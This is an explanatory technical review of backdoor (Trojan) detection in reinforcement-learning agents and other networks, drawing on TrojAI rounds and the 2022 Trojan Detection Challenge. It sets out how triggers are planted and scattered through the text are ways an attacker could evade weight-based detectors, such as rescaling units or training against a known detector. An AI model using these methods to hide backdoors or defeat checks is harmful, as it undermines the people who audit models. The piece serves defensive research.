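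How often would a defender see the cross by chance? Leaving out the start and the goal, the grid has 119 squares. The probability that five particular squares are all lava is

(10 · 9 · 8 · 7 · 6) / (119 · 118 · 117 · 116 · 115),

or about 1.4 in a million. A cross fits in 81 places, so roughly one clean episode in 9,000 contains one. (If the outer ring of the grid is wall, there is less room and the figure is about one in 1,800.) In 500 clean episodes, the chance of a cross appearing at all is about 5%, or 24% on the smaller grid. Even then, the agent may never look at it. If it does, the defender sees an agent walk into lava once in 500 episodes, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

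The attacker has the same rarity problem during training, which Ashcraft and colleagues solved by placing the cross in or near the agent's view in the poisoned episodes. They also started training on a 7 by 7 grid with five lava squares and no trigger, and moved to the full task once the average reward reached 0.8.

Agents can sometimes reach the goal without seeing the cross, and Ashcraft and colleagues count this as correct behaviour. This is probably why benign agents have a "success rate" of 23% to 25% in the poisoned environment. The backdoored agents' 93% probably includes some of these episodes too, so it may overstate how reliably the cross triggers the Trojan.

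In Colorful Memory, the agent starts in a room with a green key or a green ball, then goes down a corridor and has to choose the matching object from the two at the end. It can't see the first object and the other two at once, so it needs a recurrent network. The wall squares take random colours from a set of six. Some agents have a nine-square trigger near the end of the corridor, others have a three-square trigger in the starting room, and others need both triggers.

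These triggers differ enormously in rarity. A given nine-square pattern appears in about one in 10 million (6⁹) clean episodes, the combined pattern in about one in 2 billion, and the three-square pattern in one in 216. A defender who watches 500 clean episodes has a 90% chance of seeing the three-square pattern at least once. On average, they would see the agent go to the wrong object two or three times, but would have no obvious reason to blame the colours of three wall squares.

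Backdoored agents can also be detected in the clean environment through near misses, where the walls only resemble the trigger. Ashcraft and colleagues noticed that backdoored agents often chose the wrong object in these cases. Near misses are much more common than the trigger, with about one clean episode in 14 differing from a given three-square pattern by a single square. An agent that responded to all of these would make noticeably more mistakes than a benign one, so a careful attacker has to train the agent to ignore them.

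In four of the eight clean copies of the environment, Ashcraft and colleagues coloured the walls almost like the trigger and rewarded normal behaviour. This improved the agents and presumably also made them harder to detect. But the network then has to learn a more exact rule for recognising the trigger, which might leave its own trace in the weights.

The agent in modified Safety Gymnasium is closer to a real robot than the LavaWorld agent is. It senses the direction and distance of objects with a simulated lidar, which gives separate readings for the green target, the red hazard and the wandering teal blocks. It controls the speed of two wheels, so its actions are continuous, whereas a LavaWorld agent picks one of three actions. A detector that expects a short list of action probabilities would need changes to work here.

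The two trigger blocks stay at a set distance from the robot, at angles chosen separately for each agent. When the trigger is present, training rewards the robot for reaching the hazard and penalises it for reaching the target. Half of the agents trained with only these two blocks in the scene, and the other half trained with four. Ashcraft and colleagues expected the four-block version to be harder because the extra blocks are a distraction.

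It's debatable whether this trigger is in-distribution. Two randomly wandering blocks can easily be in the right places for a moment, but they will hardly ever follow the robot for a whole episode. Ashcraft and colleagues don't settle the question for networks with memory. Their agents process each observation separately, so for them a momentary arrangement is enough to make the trigger in-distribution.

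If that is right, the Trojan should also activate occasionally in the clean environment, for a step or two at a time. The robot would briefly steer towards the hazard and then recover, and a defender who recorded individual actions might notice this.

In-distribution triggers are in one respect easier to detect for a defender who has only the clean environment, because the trigger can appear in data they collect. But waiting for it to appear is usually hopeless. A defender who can edit the environment could arrange lava or wall colours, but would have to guess the pattern, and the nine wall squares have 10 million possible patterns. It makes more sense to look for side effects of the Trojan in the weights or in responses to ordinary observations.

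### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

For weight analysis, a lot depends on whether the models share a common ancestor. Suppose an attacker downloads a public model with weights w₀, fine-tunes it to add a Trojan, and releases the result with weights w. A defender who has the original can compute

d = w − w₀,

which contains only what fine-tuning changed. Fine-tuning usually changes little, so d is small and anything odd in it stands out. Several fine-tuned copies of one model also remain similar to each other, and the defender can compare them weight by weight.

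None of this works if each agent starts from its own random weights, because there is no shared w₀ to subtract and training takes the agents to quite different solutions. Even two agents that behave identically can have their hidden units in a different order. A layer of 64 units can be arranged in about 10⁸⁹ ways without changing what the network does, so the 500th weight in one agent has no particular relation to the 500th weight in another.

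TrojAI trained models from scratch wherever it could, partly to make the problem harder. The exceptions were mainly models too expensive to train that way, such as large language models. The LavaWorld agents are small enough to train from scratch. In Randomized LavaWorld, agents first train without triggers, but this isn't fine-tuning a shared model as long as each agent begins with its own starting weights.

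Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch, while weight analysis worked better on fine-tuned ones. The result of comparing the two approaches can therefore depend on how the evaluators trained the models.

Reese and colleagues also call training from scratch more realistic, but this is less clear. One threat they discuss is an attacker who downloads a model from Hugging Face, adds a Trojan by fine-tuning, and uploads it again under a similar name. This attack is easier to defend against if the defender can identify the original model. Training from scratch better represents a dishonest vendor who controls the whole process. These agents are small enough that an attacker could feasibly do either.

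### Other differences between the benign and backdoored agents

A labelled set is only useful for learning about backdoors if the two groups are otherwise alike, and the stopping rules in LavaWorld make this doubtful. Ashcraft and colleagues paused training every 100,000 observations and tested the agent for 100 episodes. They stopped training a benign agent once it reached the goal in more than 98% of them. A backdoored agent had to meet the same threshold and also enter lava in more than 95% of triggered episodes, so backdoored agents probably trained for longer on average.

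A detector could detect the longer training instead of the Trojan, which is the weakness that Qiu and colleagues found in Meta Neural Trojan Detection. The holdout set would not reveal this problem if its agents followed the same stopping rules as the training agents. Testing for it would require training benign LavaWorld agents well past the point where the existing ones stopped.

Modified Safety Gymnasium is better in this respect, since almost every agent, benign or backdoored, learned its task. Ashcraft and colleagues also varied the size of its networks. They used hidden layers of either 181 or 256 units so that the wider layers would have about twice as many connections between them (256² is about twice 181²). Researchers can therefore test whether extra capacity hides a Trojan. However, the 80 training agents are spread over four network designs, which leaves only about 20 of each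 to learn from.

The evaluators also chose which agents to include in the rounds. The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* offers the leftovers as a separate collection. Some were spare, and others failed the programme's standards for accuracy or for how often the trigger works. The collection includes 396 Colorful Memory agents, compared with 144 in the round itself. It could be a starting point for testing how a detector handles badly trained agents.

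The agents selected for the round may include some with unreliable backdoors. Ashcraft and colleagues report 496 benign training runs in Randomized LavaWorld, but the round contains 814 agents. If the round drew only on their training runs, at least 318 of its agents are backdoored. Only 99 backdoored agents reached 95% success with the trigger, so at least 219 of those in the round would fall below that level. This is only an inference, because the evaluators may have used other runs as well. If it is right, some of the agents that a detector misses may have backdoors that barely work.

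## Weight statistics: summarising an agent's parameters and classifying the summary

A detector can classify an agent from its weights alone, without running it. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley, one of the four research teams in TrojAI, built a simple detector that does this. It summarises each layer of a network in a few statistics and passes them to a standard classifier. Reese and colleagues report that it reached an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, so the statistics should stay the same when the units are reordered.

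### The permutation problem

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, 3x₁)
h₂ = max(0, 4x₁ + 5x₂)
y = 2h₁ − h₂

For the input (1, 1), the hidden units give 3 and 9, and the output is −3. If we list the two hidden units in the opposite order and swap their output weights to match, the output stays the same for every input. But the six weights change from 3, 0, 4, 5, 2, −1 to 4, 5, 3, 0, −1, 2, so every position holds a different number.

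The same is true of any hidden layer. Write the network as V σ(Wx + b), where W and b are the weights and biases of the hidden layer, σ is the function that each unit applies, and V contains the output weights. A permutation matrix P reorders the units, which turns W into PW, b into Pb and V into VPᵀ. Then

VPᵀ σ(PWx + Pb) = VPᵀP σ(Wx + b) = V σ(Wx + b).

The first step works because σ treats every unit alike, and the second because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

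Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* that random training is as likely to arrive at one order of hidden units as another. Suppose a Trojan always left one hidden unit with unusually large weights. That might be the 5th unit in one agent and the 50th in another. A classifier that read the weights by position would need examples with the unit in every position to learn this simple rule. An attacker can also shuffle the units on purpose without affecting the agent's performance.

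One remedy is to sort the weights into a standard order, and another is to build the symmetry into the classifier. ICSI instead computed only quantities that do not depend on the order of the weights.

### The statistics, worked out for a small matrix

Let A be the matrix of hidden-layer weights in the example network, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). For comparison, let B be a matrix with the same four numbers rearranged into rows (3, 4) and (5, 0).

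| Statistic | How to compute it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of the weights / N | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(wᵢ − mean)² / N) | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Skewness | Σ(wᵢ − mean)³ / (N · sd³) | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Kurtosis | Σ(wᵢ − mean)⁴ / (N · sd⁴) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| L1 norm | sum of the absolute values | 12 | 12 |
| Frobenius norm | √(sum of the squares) | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Entropy of a histogram (bins of width 1) | −Σ p ln p | 1.04 | 1.04 |
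| Singular values | σ₁ and σ₂, see below | 6.71 and 2.24 | 6.32 and 3.16 |
| Nuclear norm | σ₁ + σ₂ | 8.94 | 9.49 |
| Stable rank | (Frobenius norm)² / σ₁² | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Condition number | σ₁ / σ₂ | 3 | 2 |

The first seven rows depend only on which numbers the matrix contains. Skewness measures how lopsided their distribution is, and kurtosis rises when a few weights lie far from the rest. In the entropy formula, p is the share of weights in each histogram bin. Here one weight falls between 0 and 1, one between 3 and 4, and two between 4 and 5, so the shares are ¼, ¼ and ½. Entropy is highest when the weights are spread evenly over the bins. ICSI's list also includes the minimum, maximum, median and higher moments.

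The other rows depend on how the numbers are arranged. A matrix stretches some input vectors more than others, and the largest singular value σ₁ is the most it can stretch any vector. The singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, which for A has rows (9, 12) and (12, 41). Those eigenvalues solve

λ² − 50λ + 225 = 0,

so they are 45 and 5, and their square roots are 6.71 and 2.24.

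Stable rank is a rough count of how many directions matter to a layer. The ordinary rank of both A and B is 2, and it would still be 2 if the smaller singular value were a millionth of the larger. Stable rank would then be almost exactly 1. It reaches 2 only if both singular values are equal. (Reese and colleagues print the formula with an "L2 norm" that they define as the square root of the sum of squares. That is the Frobenius norm again, which would make every stable rank equal to 1. The denominator has to be the largest singular value.)

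Swapping the rows of A, as in the example network, changes nothing in the table. Replacing A with B changes the singular values, as it should, because B belongs to a different network whose first hidden unit computes 3x₁ + 4x₂. Singular values therefore add information that a histogram of the weights lacks.

Reese and colleagues often call these quantities eigenvalues, but the eigenvalues of A itself would be unsuitable because they depend on the order of its rows. Swapping the two rows changes them from 3 and 5 to 6.36 and −2.36.

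Singular values exist only for matrices, so a convolutional layer's four-dimensional block of weights must first be reshaped into one. For example, a layer with 16 filters, 3 input channels and 2 by 2 kernels has 192 weights. These could form a 16 by 12 matrix or a 48 by 4 matrix, and the singular values would differ. Either choice is safe against reordering, as long as the detector makes the same choice for every agent. The simpler statistics don't depend on how the weights are reshaped.

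ICSI computed statistics at two scales. Global extraction takes one set per layer, while local extraction takes one per channel, such as the red, green and blue channels of an image. Reese and colleagues find global extraction more efficient but say that local extraction often captures important differences. The input channels of a LavaWorld agent have a fixed order, starting with the kind of square and its colour, so a detector can compare the first channel of one agent with the first channel of another. But deeper channels are hidden units with no fixed order, and listing their statistics one after another would reintroduce the permutation problem.

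Rescaling a network's weights can change any of these statistics without changing the network's outputs. In the example network, doubling the first hidden unit's weights from (3, 0) to (6, 0) and halving its output weight from 2 to 1 leaves every output the same, but raises the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer from 7.07 to 8.77. An attacker who knew about the detector could use this to adjust the norms more or less at will. TrojAI's agents don't test this, since they were poisoned in the ordinary way, with no attempt to disguise the weights.

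### From statistics to a verdict

Twenty statistics for each of six weight matrices would give 120 features, a manageable number for a classifier trained on 238 labelled agents.

Huster and colleagues tested whether backdoored networks have larger weight norms, as one might expect because they must react strongly to a small trigger. In image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round, the norms of benign and backdoored networks overlapped so heavily that a threshold did no better than chance. A random forest given the Frobenius norm of every weight tensor separately classified 64% of unseen networks correctly. This detector is weak, but it shows that the norms of several layers can together carry information even when a single norm is useless. Huster and colleagues say they have no strong justification for why it works.

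A random forest averages the estimates of many decision trees. To produce its estimate, each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the stable rank of the second layer is below 4. Training uses a different random sample of the labelled agents for each tree and considers only a few randomly chosen features for each test. Averaging matters with so few agents because a single tree could easily overfit them.

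Gradient boosting, which ICSI also lists, builds small trees one after another. The detector keeps a score s for each agent and converts it into a probability,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

All scores might start at 0, which gives every agent a probability p of 0.5. The error b − p, where b is 1 for a backdoored agent and 0 for a benign one, is +0.5 or −0.5. The next tree learns to predict these errors from the features, and the detector adds a fraction of the tree's prediction to each agent's score. The process then repeats with the new errors.

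Both methods suit this kind of input. A tree only compares individual features with thresholds, so the features can have very different scales, such as a mean weight of 0.01 and a nuclear norm of 50. Trees can also use combinations of features, such as a high kurtosis in one layer that matters only when the stable rank of another is low.

### Results on seven rounds

Reese and colleagues give ICSI's results by round number. NIST's catalogue lists PDF malware as round 12 and object detection as round 13. The two agent rounds, 14 and 16, must be LavaWorld and Randomized LavaWorld, because Huster and colleagues report 238 and 222 models in the training sets for these rounds, which match the sizes in those releases. The order of release identifies the other rounds, with some doubt about round 18, which NIST issued in February 2024 and again in corrected form in March.

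| Round | Models | AUC | Cross-entropy | Total runtime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PDF-malware classifiers | 0.99 | 0.15 | 613 |
| 13 | object detectors | 0.75 | 0.64 | 123,545 |
| 14 | LavaWorld agents | 0.99 | 0.09 | 616 |
| 15 | question-answering models | 0.95 | 0.09 | 2,974 |
| 16 | Randomized LavaWorld agents | 0.95 | 0.23 | 1,002 |
| 17 | Android-malware classifiers | 0.99 | 0.11 | 719 |
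| 18 | network-traffic classifiers | 0.72 | 0.97 | 540 |

An AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld means that the detector ranked about one in a hundred pairs of backdoored and benign agents in the wrong order. On Randomized LavaWorld, it was five in a hundred. If half of the test agents in each round are backdoored, the standard errors of the AUCs are about 0.007 and 0.013, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Both results are good by the standard of TrojAI's first round, which NIST declared complete once detectors got their cross-entropy below 0.3465, half that of a detector that always outputs 0.5.

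The detector is also fast on LavaWorld, taking about 2.6 seconds per agent if the runtime covers the 238 test agents. Object detection took more than 34 hours in total because ICSI extracted many features there and computed singular values for a large number of tensors.

The good results on agents are a little surprising, because each agent starts from its own random weights and weight analysis usually works better on models fine-tuned from a common ancestor. The object detectors were fine-tuned, but their AUC was only 0.75. Order-free statistics don't need a common ancestor, which removes the main disadvantage of training from scratch. The agents are also much smaller than the object detectors, and Reese and colleagues expect backdoors to be harder to find in larger networks.

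Object detection differs in other ways too. Its training set had 121 models spread over three architectures, so there were only about 40 examples of each architecture for the larger number of features. The triggers in TrojAI's object-detection rounds also had varied effects, since a trigger could delete, add or move a box around an object. After its own detector failed on round 13, another TrojAI team, SRI International, suggested that such variety might leave inconsistent traces in the weights.

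The malware rounds are easier to compare because the subject stays roughly the same. The PDF and Android classifiers are small feed-forward networks that take a list of features extracted from a file, and the AUC was 0.99 for both. The network-traffic classifiers in round 18 are ResNets, a much deeper kind of image classifier, and take the first 784 bytes of a connection as a 28 by 28 image. The AUC for these was only 0.72. The larger networks may explain the drop, but the data and the triggers also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

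### Good rankings with poor probabilities

The detector has nearly the same AUC on object detection and network traffic, 0.75 and 0.72, but very different cross-entropies, 0.64 and 0.97. On network traffic it ranked models better than chance, but its probabilities were worse than always answering 0.5, which would give a cross-entropy of 0.69. Reese and colleagues attribute the variation in cross-entropy to occasional high-confidence mistakes.

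Boosting can easily produce such mistakes. Once the trees classify every training agent correctly, further trees continue to push the scores outwards, because a score of 3 means a probability of 0.95 and a score of 6 means 0.998. That lowers the cross-entropy on the training set. On a new agent whose statistics happen to resemble the wrong group, the same confidence is expensive. (Reese and colleagues don't say which classifier ICSI used in each round, so this may not be what happened.)

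A few confident mistakes could account for the detector's whole penalty on Randomized LavaWorld, which averages 0.23 over 296 test agents and totals 68. Giving an agent's true label a probability of only 1% adds 4.6 to the total, so 15 such mistakes would be enough. The same total could also come from mild doubt about every agent, with a probability of about 0.79 for each true label. A buyer would much prefer the mildly doubtful detector, because its probabilities would show which verdicts were uncertain.

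Cross-entropy can also be poor when the ranking is perfect. Suppose a detector gives 0.9 to every backdoored agent and 0.6 to every benign one. Its AUC is 1.0, but its cross-entropy is 0.51 if the groups are equally large, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag every agent. Anyone with a few labelled agents of the right kind could fix this by moving the threshold. Confident mistakes are harder to fix, because no threshold can separate agents that the detector has ranked in the wrong order.

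### What the detector needs

ICSI's pipeline could also accept clean examples, but the results above come from weights alone, without an environment or recorded observations. Using weights alone is convenient for agents, whose environments can be slow or private. It also explains how one method could cover malware, text and gridworlds with few changes.

The method does need a set of labelled models of the same kind as the suspect. The two agent rounds each contain two architectures, and a fully connected network has different layers from a convolutional one, so their statistics don't correspond one to one. A defender would have to train a separate classifier for each architecture or reduce both networks to a common set of features. Even within one architecture, a statistic such as the largest weight in the first layer could mean something different after training on another task. NIST warns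 that its leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset on which it ran the detector and don't indicate how good the detector is in general.

Legitimate changes to a model can also alter its weight statistics. Reese and colleagues mention pruning, which removes unimportant weights, and quantization, which rounds weights to fewer possible values. Both change the distribution of the weights in ways that could imitate or hide a backdoor. A benign agent compressed to fit on a small robot might have statistics unlike those of any benign agent in the training set.

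### Why do the weights differ?

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) proposes a mechanism by which backdoors in image classifiers could affect weight statistics. It examines the final layer, which has one row of weights for each class. A Trojan has to push triggered images into its target class, and in backdoored networks the average weight in that class's row tends to be higher than in the others. A detector can look for such an outlier within a single network, and the outlier also identifies the target class.

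This doesn't carry over well to the agents. A LavaWorld agent has three actions, so there would be only three rows to search for an outlier. Its Trojan also has no single target action, because the action that takes the agent into the lava depends on where it stands.

Reese and colleagues say that weight statistics give interpretable insights into how backdoors affect weights, but also that such methods may not explain why they flag a model. The second statement seems closer to the truth for the agent rounds, where the evidence consists of scores with no account of which layers or statistics produced them.

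A detector could also score highly without finding the Trojan. Backdoored LavaWorld agents probably trained for longer than benign ones, and weights often grow during training, so weight norms would likely reflect this difference.

Another possible explanation is the LavaWorld trigger, which turns observations between 0 and 10 into numbers that can exceed 200. Training changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the poisoned episodes could move those weights unusually far. The detector might then be recognising agents that trained on very large inputs. The AUC is lower on Randomized LavaWorld, which has no such inputs. This fits the explanation, although the task and the set of training agents also differ between the rounds.

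Researchers could distinguish these possibilities with fairly little compute. They could train new benign agents for as long as the backdoored ones and on the same triggered episodes, but keep rewarding them for reaching the goal. These agents would have seen the trigger without learning to do anything bad in response. If the detector still classified them as benign, its scores would be much better evidence that Trojans themselves change the weights in a detectable way.

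## Linear weight classification: a simple classifier on normalised, sorted parameters

ICSI's detector reduces each layer to a few statistics. Huster and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use the weights themselves. They treated every weight in a network as one feature and looked for a flat boundary separating benign networks from backdoored ones. They found one in most of the competitions they tried. Without running any agents, their detector reached an AUC of 1.00 on LavaWorld and 0.89 on Randomized LavaWorld.

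The classifier is logistic regression. It gives every weight wₖ a coefficient βₖ, adds up

z = β₀ + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + β_d·w_d,

and turns the total into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training looks for the coefficients with the lowest cross-entropy on the labelled networks. Because β₅ always multiplies the weight in position 5, all the networks must have the same architecture, and each architecture needs its own classifier. Huster and colleagues make an exception for tensors (single blocks of parameters, such as one layer's weights or its biases) whose size varies from network to network. They leave these out.

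### Far more weights than networks

If a defender has 250 labelled networks with 10 million weights each, the classifier could almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they had been assigned at random. A perfect training score is therefore no evidence that the classifier can detect backdoors.

Huster and colleagues first cut down the number of weights. They treat each weight as a tiny detector of its own, compute its AUC on the training networks, and keep the 1,000 weights with the largest

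σₖ = |AUCₖ − 0.5|.

A weight with an AUC of 0.2 is as useful as one with an AUC of 0.8, because the classifier can give it a negative coefficient. The procedure drops weights that are unusually high in some backdoored networks and unusually low in others, because their AUC is near 0.5. This is reasonable, since a linear classifier couldn't use them.

Weights can still pass this step by chance. If a weight is unrelated to whether a network is backdoored, its AUC on 125 backdoored and 125 benign networks has a standard error of about 0.037. Among 10 million such weights, the best 1,000 would all have an AUC above 0.64 or below 0.36. They would appear to detect backdoors fairly well but would do no better than chance on a new network.

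Large tensors make this worse. Huster and colleagues give the example of a language model whose most informative weights are the 64 in a normalisation layer, while its token embeddings have 20 million weights. If each of the 64 had an AUC of 0.60, more than 100,000 of the embedding weights would do at least as well by chance. So before choosing weights, they train a separate classifier on each tensor, test it on held-out labelled networks, and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best. A tensor full of noise can't easily pass this test, because weights that did well by chance in training stop working on the held-out networks.

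That still leaves 1,000 features for 250 networks. Regularisation helps by adding a penalty for large coefficients, typically λ·Σβₖ², to the quantity that training minimises. This keeps the classifier from relying heavily on a few weights that happen to fit, so it has to use many. To set the strength of the penalty, Huster and colleagues tried values across eight orders of magnitude. For each value, they trained on 90% of the networks and measured cross-entropy on the other 10%, repeating this 30 times with different random splits.

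Spreading the classifier's reliance across many weights works well when each carries a little evidence. A weight whose average differs between benign and backdoored models by a fifth of a standard deviation has an AUC of only 0.56. The sum of 100 such weights has an AUC of 0.92 if they vary independently. The gain is smaller in practice because real weights don't vary independently.

### Normalising, and subtracting a reference model

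Normalisation divides each tensor by the standard deviation of its weights, so only their relative sizes matter. If an attacker rescales a whole layer to disguise its norms, normalisation undoes the change, but it does not undo the rescaling of a single hidden unit. A variant divides all the network's weights by one number instead, which preserves the differences in scale between layers.

If all the networks descend from one public model, the defender can also subtract that model's weights. Suppose the source has a tensor (1.00, 2.00, 3.00), and two fine-tuned copies have (1.01, 2.00, 2.98) and (1.03, 2.00, 2.94). The copies differ from the source by

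(0.01, 0, −0.02) and (0.03, 0, −0.06).

The second copy has moved three times as far in the same direction, perhaps only because it trained for longer. Dividing each difference by its standard deviation gives (0.80, 0, −1.60) for both copies. Without the subtraction, the source's weights would dominate the standard deviation, and this similarity would be hard to see.

Subtraction moves every network by the same amount, so it can make the groups easier to separate only if normalisation follows it. Huster and colleagues found the two steps particularly effective together.

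### Sorting, and what it destroys

The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so position 5 means something different in each network trained from random weights. Huster and colleagues address this by flattening each tensor into a list and sorting it.

| Tensor | Raw | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Benign network A | 0.2, −0.5, 0.9 | −0.5, 0.2, 0.9 |
| Benign network B | 0.9, 0.2, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.2, 0.9 |
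| Backdoored network C | −0.5, 1.5, 0.2 | −0.5, 0.2, 1.5 |

A and B hold the same three values in different orders, so their raw lists differ in every position, by as much as 1.4, but their sorted lists are identical. C has one unusually large weight, which sorting always puts last, wherever it sat in the network. A linear classifier can learn to check whether the last sorted value is too large, but it can't learn from raw positions to check whether any weight in the network is too large.

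A sorted list describes in great detail how a tensor's weights are distributed. Its middle entry is the median, its ends are the minimum and maximum, and ICSI's means, norms and histograms can all be computed from it. But it doesn't record which weights belong together. The matrices with rows (3, 0), (4, 5) and (3, 4), (5, 0) compute different things and have different singular values, but both sort to 0, 3, 4, 5. If a Trojan gave one hidden unit five large weights, one for each square of a lava cross, the sorted list would contain five large numbers but wouldn't show that they belong to the same unit.

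Sorting rearranges the weights more than the problem requires. Reordering the hidden units moves whole rows of a weight matrix, while sorting also mixes the numbers within each row. Huster and colleagues tried less disruptive methods, including sorting along only some dimensions, using singular vectors, and matching units across networks first. None of these reliably beat plain sorting.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

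The clearest test of sorting used networks from a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the 3,000 networks that the organisers made for the detection track. Half are Trojaned, and their triggers are small patches or faint patterns over the whole image. The networks classify digits, photographs in 10 or 100 classes, or German traffic signs. A third of the networks formed the training set, with 250 labelled networks for each of the four tasks. The organisers deliberately made the Trojans hard to detect.

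The organisers released labels only for the training set, so Huster and colleagues repeatedly held out a tenth of it and averaged the results.

| Task | Network | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | five-layer convolutional | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | residual | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | residual | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs | vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

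The 0.44 and 0.54 in the unsorted column are evidence that the held-out networks did not influence which weights the detector kept. With so many weights to choose from, such a leak would have made even noise look informative and pushed both values far above chance.

Other entrants did better with similar ideas. The winning team, Exness, reached an AUC of 0.9998, using simple statistics of each layer's parameters for the digit and photograph networks. Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which uses only a network's outputs, scored 0.63 on the same test set. In a final round, the organisers made 500 Trojaned digit classifiers with a method that one of the teams had submitted. Meta Neural Trojan Detection fell to 0.50 on this round, while two teams scored 1.00, one of them by running a deep classifier directly on the parameters. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised, and concluded that Trojans that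 evade existing detectors may not evade new ones. Attackers can still lower a known detector's accuracy by training against it.

### TrojAI rounds with a shared source

In the TrojAI image and text rounds that Huster and colleagues entered, the models of each architecture derive from a standard public model. Their base version subtracts that model's weights, normalises each tensor and selects tensors, but doesn't sort the weights. The other rows change one or more of those steps.

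| Version (AUC) | Object detection, round 10 | Image classification, round 11 | Object detection, round 13 | Question answering, round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| No reference model | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| No tensor selection | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Sorted | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Sorted, whole model normalised | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
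| Sorted, no reference model | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Sorted, no reference model, no normalisation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Best competing entry | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Outside round 13, subtracting the reference model adds 0.02 to 0.07 to the unsorted version's score, and tensor selection adds 0.01 to 0.06. Both help, but the classifier does well without either. Sorting doesn't lower the score in two of the rounds, but lowers it a lot in question answering. Huster and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models already represent things in much the same positions, so sorting discards information without solving a problem. Their separate results for each architecture in round 11 are consistent with this, with two of the three falling from 0.98 or more to about 0.80 after sorting. They don't explain why the sorted version still scored 0.99 on the leaderboard.

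Every version failed in round 13, where the training and test models had different triggers and came from different distributions. Only an entry based on trigger inversion scored above 0.8.

The method also generally needs about 50 training models of each architecture. TrojAI's ninth round had 210 training models for nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. After Huster and colleagues added the released test models to the training set, the classifiers averaged an AUC of 0.77 on the holdout models, and none scored below 0.6.

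### The agent rounds

| Version (AUC / cross-entropy) | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Unsorted | 1.00 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
| Unsorted, no tensor selection | 1.00 / 0.05 | 0.82 / 0.74 |
| Sorted | 1.00 / 0.05 | 0.87 / 0.65 |
| Sorted, whole model normalised | 1.00 / 0.10 | 0.83 / 0.74 |
| Sorted, no normalisation | 0.99 / 0.09 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Best competing entry | 1.00 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.06 |

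The agents have no common source, and turning reference subtraction on or off did not change any score. LavaWorld is too easy to reveal differences between versions of the classifier. On Randomized LavaWorld, normalisation and tensor selection each raise the score by 0.06 or 0.07.

Surprisingly, sorting doesn't help on these agents. The unsorted version scored 0.89 and the sorted one 0.87, practically a tie given a standard error of about 0.02. In the 2022 challenge, sorting made a failing detector work on models that began from random weights, as these agents did. Reese and colleagues conclude that linear classification works especially well when combined with sorting, but the results from the agent rounds don't support this.

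One possible explanation is that the difference between benign and backdoored agents affects a whole layer at once. If all the weights in a layer shift slightly, the shift is present at every position, so the order of the units hardly matters. In LavaWorld, a trigger that makes every input far too large could plausibly cause such a shift. Some positions are also comparable without sorting, such as the biases in the output layer, because there is one for each action and the actions have the same order in every agent.

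On Randomized LavaWorld, the unsorted version's cross-entropy is no better than that of answering 0.5 for every agent. Huster and colleagues chose the penalty to minimise cross-entropy on held-out training agents, so this poor result suggests that the test agents differ somewhat from the training agents. ICSI's statistics did better on both measures, so individual weights seem to offer no advantage over summary statistics here.

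### Trojan, or trace of production?

A classifier may detect how the backdoored networks were produced, such as with longer training or an extra training stage, without learning anything about Trojans.

This objection is a serious one for the 2022 challenge. Huster and colleagues and Reese and colleagues both describe its networks as starting from random weights. But Mazeika and colleagues made each Trojaned network by fine-tuning a clean one, and they mention no second stage of training for the clean networks. If there was none, every Trojaned network in the dataset had extra training and no clean network did.

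This reading would explain several of the results. Detectors that use parameters were nearly perfect, while Meta Neural Trojan Detection, which uses outputs, was close to chance. Mazeika and colleagues infer that it may be hard to insert a Trojan without leaving a large mark on the parameters, but extra fine-tuning would leave a mark too. The unsorted detector's perfect score on CIFAR-100 is also suspicious, because a Trojan confined to a few hidden units would appear in different positions in different networks. The organisers could test this by fine-tuning some clean networks on clean images for the same length of time and checking whether the detectors flag them.

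TrojAI provides more indirect evidence. Reese and colleagues report that training epochs, batch size and learning rate significantly affect detector accuracy. They also took poisoned question-answering models whose triggers worked too poorly for the official round. Most of these models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on trigger success, while the official models had to exceed 0.75. The evaluators ran every detector the funded teams had submitted by March 2024, and the median fall in AUC was less than 0.05.

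So the detectors were nearly as good at spotting a backdoor that barely works. This could be because they recognise the poisoned training run, or because a weak Trojan changes the weights in much the same way as a strong one. The experiment doesn't show which. The result was different on a later language-model round. Of four detectors with perfect scores on the official models, the worst fell to roughly chance on a set with less reliable triggers, though that set had only 12 Trojaned models.

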